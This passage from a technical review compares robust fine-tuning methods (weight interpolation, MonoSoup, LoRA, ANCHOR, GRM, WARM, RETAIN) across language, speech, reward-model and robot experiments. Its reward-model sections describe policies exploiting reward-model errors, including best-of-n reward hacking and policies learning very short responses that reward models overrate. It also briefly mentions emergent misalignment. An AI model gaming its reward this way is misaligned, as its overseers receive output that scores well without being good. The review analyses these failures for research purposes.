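MonoSoup would be ordinary interpolation if both coefficients equalled α. Because they sum to 1, it shrinks both parts of the change and, like interpolation, pulls the model back towards its pretrained weights. The two methods gave almost the same results on CLIP ViT-B/32. One fine-tuned model scored 78.1 on ImageNet and 46.7 on the five variants. Interpolation at the best α raised these scores to 78.8 and 52.5, and MonoSoup raised them to 78.9 and 53.1. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not apply ordinary interpolation to Qwen3, but given this similarity, their MonoSoup results on that language model are a reasonable hint of how interpolation would perform.

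They fine-tuned Qwen3 on a mixture of maths and multiple-choice questions, then tested it on harder maths. They report gains of 9.2 points over the pretrained model on two of the tests, GSM-Plus and GSM8K-Platinum, but most of the improvement came from fine-tuning rather than MonoSoup. On GSM-Plus, the pretrained model scored 22.5, one of the fine-tuned models scored 30.8, and the same fine-tuned model scored 31.9 after MonoSoup.

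Across three fine-tuned models and five tests, MonoSoup improved on plain fine-tuning by at most 1.9 points. The three models differed only in learning-rate schedule and training length, yet their scores on GSM8K-Platinum ranged from 55.6 to 58.5, so the training schedule mattered more than MonoSoup. MonoSoup still improved every score, including those on tests similar to the training data, which is mildly encouraging.

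### Maths in other languages

A second experiment gives a better test of shift. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-0.6B fine-tuned only on English maths problems. They used MGSM, a multilingual set of maths problems, and subjects missing from the fine-tuning data. Scores are percentages, and the row for the seven other languages is an unweighted average of the published results.

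| | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | MonoSoup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (English maths) | 42.1 | 44.8 | 48.9 |
| MGSM, English | 45.2 | 40.4 | 47.6 |
| MGSM, seven other languages | 30.7 | 29.1 | 31.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 31.5 | 32.9 | 33.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 37.4 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| MMLU, humanities | 36.7 | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 47.6 | 52.5 | 55.4 |

MonoSoup beat both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model on most of these tests, much as interpolation does on images. In the seven other languages, it scored 2.7 points higher than the fine-tuned model and 1.1 points higher than the pretrained one. The 1.1-point margin is uncertain because the models sampled their answers at random and the researchers used only one seed.

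The fine-tuned model's largest loss on MGSM, 4.8 points, was in English, the only language in the fine-tuning data. MonoSoup's largest gain was also in English. These results do not fit Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' explanation that the losses came from erosion of the model's other languages. Fine-tuning had also improved results on GSM8K, which tests maths in English too. One difference between the tests is that the MGSM prompts contained eight worked examples and the GSM8K prompts contained none. Fine-tuning may have made the model worse at using examples in a prompt, which would be the loss of an existing skill rather than a failure to do maths in a new language.

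The bottom four rows of the table test skills the model had before fine-tuning on maths, and fine-tuning did not lower its score on any of them. MonoSoup's gains on these tests therefore can't show that the method prevents forgetting.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA may not protect a model by itself, even though it leaves the original weights frozen. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B with LoRA on 100,000 maths examples, then applied MonoSoup to the fine-tuned model.

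| | Pretrained | LoRA | LoRA with MonoSoup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.1 | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| MGSM, English | 45.2 | 32.4 | 34.8 |
| MGSM, German | 28.8 | 23.6 | 24.8 |
| MGSM, Chinese | 40.0 | 30.8 | 33.6 |
| MGSM, Japanese | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.2 |

They correctly present the last column as a consistent improvement over LoRA, but its scores look poor beside the pretrained scores from their earlier experiment, which used the same test procedure. Training on maths with LoRA lowered accuracy on English maths by 10 to 13 points. MonoSoup recovered only a small part of that loss, while setting α to 0 would have recovered all of it.

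The recovery was probably so small because LoRA here restricted each layer's change to at most eight directions. MonoSoup treats large and small directions differently, and with LoRA there are few small ones to treat. LoRA also doesn't limit how far the weights can move along those directions, so a high learning rate can still do damage. This single training run, at one learning rate, shows that LoRA is not enough to keep a model's abilities, but not that LoRA is worse than training all the weights.

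### Harmful behaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a more troubling side effect, in which narrow fine-tuning produces broadly harmful behaviour. Constraining a model to stay close to its starting point might limit this, provided the starting model behaved well. The maths experiments can't show whether it does, because a model could keep its MMLU score and still give dangerous health advice.

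A test would have to count harmful answers to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data and measure how well the model learned the narrow task. Without the second measurement, a constraint could look effective only because it stopped the model from learning the task.

The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the text used to compute it. In a generative model, the penalty compares next-token probabilities at every position instead of class probabilities. If the developer computes it only on the fine-tuning examples, it penalizes changes that the task requires and only indirectly limits changes to answers on other questions. Computing it on unrelated prompts limits unwanted changes elsewhere more directly, but only for the kinds of prompts the developer included.

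### Turkish speech recognition

Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, also outputs text, so its original weights are a usable starting point for interpolation. The usual metric is word error rate (lower is better), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned a smaller version of Whisper with LoRA on 997 hours of Turkish speech. The fine-tuned model ranked first on a public leaderboard's media recordings, with an error rate of 9.0 per cent against 11.9 for the best unmodified model. On the leaderboard's private set of noisy recordings, its error rate was 12.8 per cent, against 11.9 for the Whisper model it started from.

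He confirmed the problem on another group's test. The group had taken 100 recordings of people reading Turkish sentences aloud and made 20 versions of each by adding noise and compression. He also averaged the leaderboard model with a second fine-tuned model, trained on artificially degraded audio.

| | Clean recordings | All 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 6.6 | 10.9 |
| Leaderboard model | 9.2 | 13.5 |
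| Model trained on degraded audio | 8.0 | 13.1 |
| Average of the two fine-tuned models | 8.7 | 13.1 |

The weight-averaged model performed between the two models on clean recordings and matched the better one overall. This result provides little evidence about whether weight interpolation can restore robustness, because both models had lost robustness and the average did not include the original Whisper. The second model also started from the first one's weights, so any damage from the first round of training could have carried over.

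Gündüz later fine-tuned a larger Whisper model on a more varied 875-hour collection and interpolated it towards its original weights, with α from 0.3 to 0.7. His main test set came from TSC, a corpus of YouTube speech that also supplied 184 hours of the training data. Errors on this test rose steadily as α fell. This shows that mixing in a weaker model reduces accuracy on familiar kinds of recording, as it did for PaliGemma on VQAv2, but it does not show that interpolation fails under shift.

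FLEURS-TR, a set of read sentences held out of training, was the better test of distribution shift. The table gives error rates on this set, on the TSC test and on synthetic medical speech.

| | TSC test | FLEURS-TR | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 20.28 | 8.26 | 4.68 |
| Fine-tuned | 17.06 | 8.34 | 3.88 |
| Average of three checkpoints | 17.01 | 8.16 | 3.71 |

At α = 0.7, interpolation gave 8.32 on FLEURS-TR. The original and fine-tuned models differed by only 0.08 points on that test, so interpolation had almost no loss to reverse. Changing how the model searched for the best transcript shifted scores by more, 0.2 to 0.4 points. The leaderboard model would have been more informative because fine-tuning had worsened its score by 2.6 points on the 20-version test.

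The checkpoint average, which combines the weights saved at three points in one training run, did best on all three tests. It is much like the running average that matched interpolation in the 2021 CLIP experiments. On FLEURS-TR, the checkpoint average's advantage over the original model was within the margin of error, and Gündüz claims only a tie. He had used another part of FLEURS to decide when to stop training, which may have slightly favoured the fine-tuned models.

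Gündüz's most useful advice for anyone choosing α is to include at least one test set that someone else collected independently. He ranked the candidate models by their errors on the TSC and medical tests, which both came from sources that also fed the training data. Such a ranking favours models that fit those sources, so it will tend to favour values of α near 1 whatever happens elsewhere. An earlier in-house test had the same problem. It placed a fine-tuned model ahead of the original Whisper, although the fine-tuned model did worse on the other group's recordings. Using 4,181 clips instead of 120 did not fix the problem.

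### The same speech data with a different model

Fine-tuning a speech model on a narrow set of recordings doesn't always make it worse on others. Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper and MMS, a multilingual speech model, on the same 12.5 hours of crowdsourced Kazakh recordings, then tested them on five other kinds of recording from the same corpus. Neither model had seen the corpus in pretraining, and he used LoRA to train a similar share of the weights in each (2.0 and 1.6 per cent). The table gives the change in word error rate in points; negative numbers are improvements.

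| | Whisper | MMS |
|---|---|---|
| All five kinds | +2.2 | −3.5 |
| Parliament | −10.0 | −3.5 |
| Television news | +1.8 | −4.4 |
| Radio | +3.6 | −3.4 |
| Talk shows | +6.6 | −1.5 |
| Podcasts | +6.7 | −2.9 |

Whisper improved on formal, prepared speech, which was most like the training recordings, and did worst on casual conversation. MMS improved on everything. Repeating the training with two other random seeds barely changed the overall results.

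MMS had no overall loss for interpolation to repair, and a proximity penalty might even have reduced the benefit of fine-tuning. Gündüz suspects that the difference between the models lies in Whisper's decoder, which predicts each piece of text from the text before it and may have adapted to the wording and style of the training sentences. MMS labels short slices of audio and has no such decoder. But the two models also differ in size, pretraining and starting accuracy, and MMS may have had more to learn. Gündüz did not try freezing Whisper's decoder during fine-tuning, which would have tested his explanation more directly.

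## Reward models

A reward model usually starts from a language model and has to give each response a score, so it needs a new output layer, as a BERT classifier does. Whisper, by contrast, keeps its output layer in fine-tuning.

Staying close to the pretrained model can still make a reward model more accurate on unfamiliar preference data, depending on the method. In a 2026 comparison, penalties on the weights or hidden states helped, but averaging the starting and fine-tuned weights equally ruined the model. Even the best-balanced penalty gained only about a point on average. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor predictor of how reliable a reward model remains once a policy starts optimizing its score.

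### From language model to scorer

A language model turns a prompt x and a response y into a sequence of vectors, its hidden states, and its output layer uses them to predict the next token. To build a reward model, a developer adds a new output with a single row of weights, w, and typically applies it to the last hidden state, h:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

The training data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one an annotator preferred. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss for one pair is

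L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

When both responses have the same score, the model gives each a 50 per cent probability of being the preferred one, and the loss is 0.69. When the preferred response scores 2 points higher, its probability rises to 88 per cent and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score.

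Like BERT's new output layer, w usually starts as random numbers, so at α = 0 the model can only guess.

### Changes in prompts, responses and annotators

The prompts given to a reward model change when users ask about new subjects. The responses it scores change when a different language model writes them or when the same one is trained further. The annotators can also change, which can change the standard for a good response.

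A change of annotators can reverse the preference labels used to train a reward model, because two groups can prefer opposite responses in the same pair. The ImageNet variants have no equivalent shift, since a sketch of a lemon is still labelled a lemon. Preserving pretrained features doesn't determine which group's preferences the reward model should now match. Even annotators on one project often disagree. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 72.6 per cent among the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant.

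An early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), separately measured the effects of changes in prompts and in responses. It took a reward model trained on English summaries and machine-translated the test data into French, Spanish and German. The prompt was the text to summarize. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, both in per cent.

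| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by 2 points. LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted and deleted words at random, and found that even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than they expected. This tolerance may be a weakness, because a model that can rank two summaries without a readable source text probably relies more on how well they are written than on whether they are correct.

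The model was most overconfident on mildly scrambled responses, where accuracy fell faster than confidence. LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect shifted inputs using only the two reward scores, r₁ and r₂, combined as −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). This measure ranked a shifted example above an ordinary one 77 per cent of the time when they translated both the prompt and the responses, but only 63 per cent when they translated just the prompt (chance is 50 per cent).

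The study tested only one already trained reward model, so its results show where accuracy drops but not which fine-tuning method preserves it. Translation may also have changed which summary was better in some pairs.

### Training on one preference dataset and testing on others

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did compare fine-tuning methods. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. It is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In the Llama version:

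1. They split the training pairs of one preference dataset in half.
2. They trained a weak teacher, with 1 billion weights, on the dataset's own labels for one half.
3. For each pair in the other half, the teacher gave a probability q that response a was better than response b.
4. A student with 8 billion weights learned to match those probabilities. With p = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), its loss was L_weak = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).
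5. They tested the student on held-out pairs from the same dataset and, with no further training, on two other datasets.

They repeated this with each of three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets as the source, and with two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 8 billion parameters). All models used LoRA, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

The datasets differ in several ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 but 56 in Anthropic Helpful. For the Anthropic labels, people chose between two responses. For HelpSteer3, several people graded how much better one response was than the other. The UltraFeedback labels come from GPT-4's ratings. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of prompts, responses and annotators.

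Their own method, ANCHOR, penalizes movement in the hidden states. A frozen copy of the pretrained model reads the same text as the student, and the penalty measures the distance between their last-layer vectors, hₜ and h⁰ₜ, at each token t of a response:

D(x, y) = (1/(dN)) Σₜ ‖hₜ − h⁰ₜ‖²

Here N is the number of response tokens and d the length of each vector. The full loss for a pair is

L = L_weak + λ[ D(x, a) + D(x, b) ]

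The developer discards the frozen copy after training, so the method needs no extra compute when the model is used. It added about 14 per cent to training time in one representative run.

To compare methods, Le and colleagues defined a net transfer score. If A_m and A_w are the accuracies of the student and the weak teacher, S is the source dataset and E another dataset, then

NTS(S, E) = [ A_m(E) − A_w(E) ] − max(0, A_w(S) − A_m(S))

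The score is the student's gain over its teacher on the new dataset, minus any loss on the source dataset. In the transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, a method called SEAM gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, for a score of −5.72. It would have ranked first on that transfer by gain alone.

A positive score can be unimpressive because the comparison is with a much smaller model. Ordinary students also scored above zero in most cases, so a method should be judged by how much it improves on an ordinary student.

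### Penalties and interpolation compared

Le and colleagues compared ANCHOR with simpler ways of limiting fine-tuning, using Llama with HelpSteer3 as the source. They report most results as gains or losses relative to the teacher. The table converts these to accuracies in per cent.

| | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
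| Ordinary student (α = 1) | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.75 | 75.4 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 56.8 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.25 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 48.5 |
| Early stopping | 76.5 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
| Smaller LoRA update | 75.5 | 55.8 | 70.0 |
| L2-SP | 76.7 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Student trained on HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

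Interpolating evenly (α = 0.5), which worked well for CLIP, left the student 17.2 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3. Interpolating at α = 0.75 helped a little. Compared with the ordinary student, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points on Anthropic Helpful and 0.5 on UltraFeedback, but lowered it by 0.3 on HelpSteer3.

The penalties did better. L2-SP, which penalizes movement in the weights, had the best result on UltraFeedback, 9.03 points above the teacher, compared with 7.93 for ANCHOR. On Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR did better, gaining 8.19 points to L2-SP's 4.16. These L2-SP figures come from the penalty strength that did best on UltraFeedback. At a tenth of that strength, L2-SP gained 7.58 on UltraFeedback and 6.16 on Anthropic Helpful. Because changing the strength can shift the results by two points in either direction, the comparison is stronger evidence for using a penalty than for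 choosing one of the two over the other.

Another test suggests that the benefit lies in the hidden states. Le and colleagues froze the trained students, fitted a new linear output to each using HelpSteer3's own labels, and measured accuracy again. On Anthropic Helpful, accuracy was 60.0 per cent with ANCHOR's hidden states and 55.1 per cent with the ordinary student's.

Llama with HelpSteer3 is a favourable case for ANCHOR. Across all 24 combinations of model, source and new dataset, ordinary students scored an average of 6.4 points below a model trained on the new dataset's own labels. ANCHOR reduced this gap by only 0.9 points, to 5.5. Its net transfer score was lower than the ordinary student's in only two of the 24 combinations, but in 12 it was higher by less than a point.

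Students trained on the source dataset's own labels also fell 5.2 points short on average, so better labels would not have removed most of the gap. ANCHOR may mainly have kept students from copying their teachers' mistakes, or it may have made what they learned more transferable. Training a student with ANCHOR on the dataset's own labels would help distinguish these explanations, but Le and colleagues did not try this. It is therefore uncertain whether their results apply to a developer who trains directly on human preferences.

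### The Qwen failures and the limits of staying close

ANCHOR lowered the student's score when Qwen was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The teacher and the ordinary student both scored 59.4 per cent, while the student with ANCHOR scored 56.8. A stronger penalty reduced this to 54.3, and anchoring the middle layers gave 55.4. A student trained on HelpSteer3's own labels also scored below the teacher, at 58.4, so the teacher's mistakes cannot fully explain the result. The labels in the two datasets may reflect different preferences.

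With Qwen, interpolation at α = 0.75 lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on HelpSteer3 and 4 points on Anthropic Helpful compared with the ordinary student. Interpolation also lowered every score when Llama was trained on RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. The modest benefit at α = 0.75 appeared in only one of the three settings that Le and colleagues tested.

Le and colleagues compared the students' hidden states with the original Llama's, using two standard measures of similarity. The strongest penalty, λ = 10⁻², kept them closest, but the weakest, 10⁻⁴, gave the best or equal-best accuracy in all nine comparisons across three settings. An even weaker penalty might have done better, since they tested none between 10⁻⁴ and zero. Preserving too much of the original model kept the students from learning the preferences, much as EWC and WiSE-FT limited how well image models learned sketches.

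### Why interpolation collapsed

An even interpolation between the starting model and the ordinary student scored 56.8 per cent on HelpSteer3. If the starting model only guesses, choosing between the two models at random would score about 63 per cent, so the low-loss path that interpolation requires was missing.

The new output layer, w, may be the reason. Le and colleagues describe scaling the LoRA update towards the pretrained weights, but they do not say whether they also interpolated w. Either choice causes a problem, as it does with BERT's output layer. If w kept its trained values, it would not match the averaged network's hidden states, and if it was interpolated, its trained values would be mixed with initial values that are usually random.

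Merely shrinking w would have done no harm, since multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

Both problems come from adding an output that the pretrained model lacked. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against preserving pretrained features, and the gains from the penalties suggest that preserving them helps. A fairer test would first train w on the frozen network and interpolate from there.

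Training a new output on a frozen language model would give a starting point better than guessing. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), Yang, Ding and colleagues trained a small two-layer output on a frozen Gemma model with 2 billion weights. It scored 63.8 per cent on in-distribution pairs, where guessing would score 50, compared with 72.1 per cent when they fine-tuned the network too. An output with a single row of weights might do somewhat worse than the two-layer one.

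### Keeping the ability to write

Yang and colleagues' own method, GRM, keeps the language model's text output alongside the new reward output. Both outputs read the same hidden states, and the loss trains them together:

L = (1 − c)L_reward + cL_text, where L_text = −log σ(β log π(y⁺ | x))

Here π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the text output gives to the preferred response. The weight c is 0.01 by default, and β is 0.1. Unlike ANCHOR, this loss lets the hidden states change freely as long as they remain useful for generating text.

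The next table compares GRM with ordinary fine-tuning and with the frozen network. Unified-Feedback is the training dataset. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers.

| Training pairs | Test set | Frozen network | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
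| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than the frozen network in distribution but 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment, the kind of damage LP-FT is meant to prevent. But the two were level on MT-Bench, and with 400,000 pairs ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on all three tests. GRM still added 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment with the larger dataset, so its benefit was not limited to small datasets.

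Some of that benefit may come from extra training on good responses rather than from preserving old abilities. To check, Yang and colleagues computed the text loss on a sample of general pretraining text instead of on the preferred responses. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well as standard GRM. With 40,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning scored 70.3 on HHH-Alignment, the version with pretraining text scored 74.5, and standard GRM scored 78.7. Preserving general writing ability was thus enough for about half the gain with the smaller dataset, and the rest depended on using the preferred responses.

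### Averaging several reward models

WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, avoids the problem of an untrained starting point by never returning to it. Ramé and colleagues' procedure is a model soup with some extra care at the start:

1. Fine-tune a language model to follow instructions.
2. Add a reward output and train it first with the network frozen.
3. Fine-tune M copies on the same preference data, varying the data order and settings such as the learning rate.
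4. Average the weights of all M copies, including their reward outputs.

The copies can also start from different checkpoints of the run in step 1. Each copy's output starts from trained values and has adapted to its own network. The clusters of BERT classifiers showed that this still does not guarantee a low-loss path between copies, so Ramé and colleagues tested for one.

The reward models were small versions of Google's PaLM, trained to rank summaries using labels from a larger PaLM. The out-of-distribution test had 92,000 pairs of summaries from other models. Interpolating the weights of two reward models gave accuracy at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of their separate accuracies, so accuracy did not collapse between them. But all the accuracies, with or without weight averaging, lay between about 75.8 and 76.5 per cent. Averaging two reward models raised accuracy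 on fixed pairs of summaries by less than a percentage point.

Averaging the weights of several reward models gave almost the same accuracy as averaging their scores (an ensemble), but required running only one model. But when Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble and did slightly better on new data.

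They explain this with a simplified two-layer model. Suppose a feature, such as a particular turn of phrase, influences the score in a fraction p of the training runs. In a large ensemble, the feature's weight is p. Averaging the models' parameters scales the feature by p in each layer, so its weight is p². A feature that influences the score in one run in five has a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the averaged model.

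By the same calculation, a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight either way, because p and p² both equal 1. Ramé and colleagues note that if all the reward models rely on a summary's length, WARM probably will too.

### When a policy optimizes the score

A policy that optimizes the reward model's score searches for high-scoring responses, including ones that the model overrates, whereas a fixed test set contains responses that the policy did not write.

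The simplest search is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Suppose a reward model is accurate except for 1 per cent of responses, which are bad but receive its highest scores. About 2 per cent of random pairs contain such a response, so the model can be very accurate on a fixed test. But best-of-n selects a bad response about 4 per cent of the time with n = 4, about 63 per cent with n = 100, and about 98 per cent with n = 405.

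*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a similar case by corrupting only the highest scores of an otherwise accurate reward model. As n grew, best-of-n became more likely to select an overrated response.

Le and colleagues ran a mild version of this test, using four candidate responses per prompt from UltraFeedback. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best response 48.9 per cent of the time with ANCHOR and 45.2 per cent without it. Choosing among four candidates is only weak optimisation against a reward model, and they did not train a policy on its scores.

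Yang and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 405 candidate responses. They trained these models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a separate "gold" reward model, which also scored the chosen responses. Among the 7-billion-weight models, GRM's choices improved the gold score by 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. The researchers also trained policies by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. The gold score and the reward model's own score both rose with GRM, but with the ordinary reward model the gold score soon fell while the model's own score kept rising.

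These policies were trained without a KL penalty to keep them near their starting point, which made the test unusually severe. GPT-4o compared the policies on 100 prompts and rated the one trained with GRM better on 68 and the one trained with the ordinary reward model better on 27. With the 7-billion-parameter reward models, the split was 73 to 21.

Better accuracy on pairs did not always bring this resistance. Label smoothing discourages overconfident predictions. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs, it raised the score on RewardBench, a collection of fixed pairs, from 68.2 to 72.1. But in the policy experiments, which used a different training set, the gold score fell quickly with label smoothing, and Yang and colleagues found the method worse than the other baselines.

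WARM shows the opposite combination, a tiny gain on preference pairs and a large one for the policy. A policy trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the best single model. The judge was the same large PaLM model that had labelled the training data, so the figure reflects that model's preferences, and people might have judged differently. In the best-of-n experiments, the second most accurate individual reward model sometimes chose better summaries than the most accurate one. Ramé and colleagues conclude that picking the right reward model is not trivial.

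With averaging, policies still exploited the reward model's errors, but later in training. Their scores from an independent reward model rose and then collapsed as training continued. Averaging more models delayed the collapse further, but the best policy was no better with ten models than with six.

When reward models are combined in an ensemble, the remaining errors may be ones they all share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies against ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*, which should help if the members disagree about bad responses. In one task, all the reward models gave high scores to very short responses, the policies learned to write them, and the ensemble brought little improvement. A policy can move to responses so unlike the training data that every member makes the same mistake, and the developer then can't use disagreement to detect it.

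More recent reward models still have weaknesses that a policy could exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one that exploits a known weakness. Eight open reward models chose the good response in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs on average, but several did worse than chance on particular weaknesses. On pairs labelled "hedge stripping", a 3-billion-weight model from the GRM family chose the good response only 21.4 per cent of the time. Larger models were not reliably better, since a 20-billion-weight model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of pair.

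## Robot policies fine-tuned on demonstrations

A robot policy trained on demonstrations only learns to copy recorded actions, so it has no reward model to exploit. But its actions determine what it observes next, and a small mistake can lead it into situations missing from the demonstrations.

In 2025, a weight-interpolation method called RETAIN produced large gains on two real robot tasks. Two other groups have since tested it in simulation, with worse results. In one study, it was far less successful than ordinary fine-tuning. In the other, it gained 3 points under distribution shift but lost almost 5 in the original setting. The studies all differed in the pretrained policy, the interpolation coefficient α and the length of fine-tuning.

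### From images to actions

Most of the policies in these studies are vision-language-action models, which have three parts:

- An image encoder turns the camera pictures into vectors.
- A language model reads those vectors together with an instruction, such as "wipe the whiteboard".
- An action output turns the result into movements. Some models write movements as tokens and predict them one at a time, like words. Others use a separate network, the action expert, which starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over several steps.

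To collect training data, a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records what the cameras see and what the robot does. The policy then learns to give the recorded actions a high probability, which researchers call behavioural cloning:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ, T)

Here sₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the demonstrator's action, T is the instruction, and N is the number of recorded steps. This is supervised learning with actions in place of class labels, and unlike reinforcement learning, it uses no reward.

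Unlike an image classifier, a robot policy has to make a series of predictions to complete a task. If a task takes 40 predictions and one bad prediction ruins it, a policy that is right 99 per cent of the time would finish 67 per cent of its attempts, and one that is right 98 per cent of the time would finish only 45 per cent. A policy that can recover from mistakes will do better, but one that has overfitted to a few smooth demonstrations may be unable to. Accuracy on recorded actions is therefore a poor guide to success, and researchers have to run the policy, which is slow on a real robot.

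### RETAIN on a real robot

*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced RETAIN and tested it on a real robot arm. The policy was pretrained on DROID, a collection of about 76,000 robot-arm demonstrations, and on further data owned by the company Physical Intelligence. It produces actions in the same format before and after fine-tuning, so it avoids the untrained output that made interpolation difficult for reward models.

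The fine-tuning demonstrations covered two tasks. Fifty showed a whiteboard being wiped, with five starting positions and two orientations of the eraser. Another 100 showed a plate being put in a dish rack, with five colours of plate and two racks. Each task's demonstrations came from a single setting, but the test scenes changed the background, the objects and the camera angle.

Each task had three altered scenes. The researchers tried α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on one scene, kept the best value, and tested it on the other two. This avoids choosing α on the test data, though the three scenes for each task were variations of the same task in one laboratory.

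The ordinary fine-tuning methods scored 70 to 80 per cent in the original setting but averaged 30 to 50 per cent in the altered scenes. In those scenes, RETAIN scored more than 60 per cent on the plates and close to 80 per cent on the whiteboard, where it did about as well as in the original setting. It beat the pretrained policy and the other fine-tuned policies, including a LoRA version and one with a frozen language model.

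These figures come from ten trials per policy in each evaluation, and Yadav and colleagues give no confidence intervals in the text. If each trial was scored only as a success or a failure, eight successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 49 to 94 per cent, and four in ten with a rate of about 17 to 69 per cent. RETAIN led on both tasks, so luck is a less likely explanation, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

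The scores also include partial credit, so they are not strictly success rates. Picking up the eraser earned 0.2, making the wiping motion brought the total to 0.8, and erasing at least 90 per cent of the text brought it to 1. A policy that always made the wiping motion but never erased enough text would score 80 per cent. Policies fine-tuned only on the new demonstrations typically did the whole task or failed completely, while RETAIN usually completed at least part of it. Partial credit therefore favours RETAIN, and its lead in finished tasks may be smaller.

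RETAIN also kept the policy's old skills. It did about as well as the pretrained policy in 44 further trials across 17 instructions. The researchers chose tasks they expected the pretrained policy to do reasonably well. Two of the instructions were to clean a whiteboard and to put a plate in a dish rack, so the pretrained policy may already have learned something relevant to both of the "new" tasks.

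Interpolation worked better in almost every comparison when fine-tuning used co-training, which mixes pretraining data with the new demonstrations. Co-training alone nearly always helped the policy keep its old skills but did not always help in altered scenes. The replay buffer tested on image classifiers had the same limitation.

### Smaller gains in the LIBERO simulator

LIBERO is a simulator for household tasks with a robot arm. Yadav and colleagues pretrained a policy on 5,300 demonstrations of 117 LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned it on three new tasks, such as putting two mugs on two plates, with about 45 demonstrations of each. They ran 50 trials in each altered scene. RETAIN again did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but its lead over co-training was smaller than on the real robot.

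The paper attributes this to the policy's pretraining data, which was far less varied. The scoring may also have contributed, because the simulator counted only finished tasks.

In a separate experiment on the real plate task, the researchers varied the pretraining data, using 20,000 DROID demonstrations, all of DROID, or DROID plus Physical Intelligence's data. In altered scenes, the gain from interpolation grew with the amount of data, while results in the original setting stayed similar. With the most data, the interpolated policy did nearly as well in altered scenes as in the original one. This is the best evidence that RETAIN passes on something learned in pretraining, but it covers only one task and three policies. Each policy also made roughly one pass through its pretraining data, so those with more data trained for longer.

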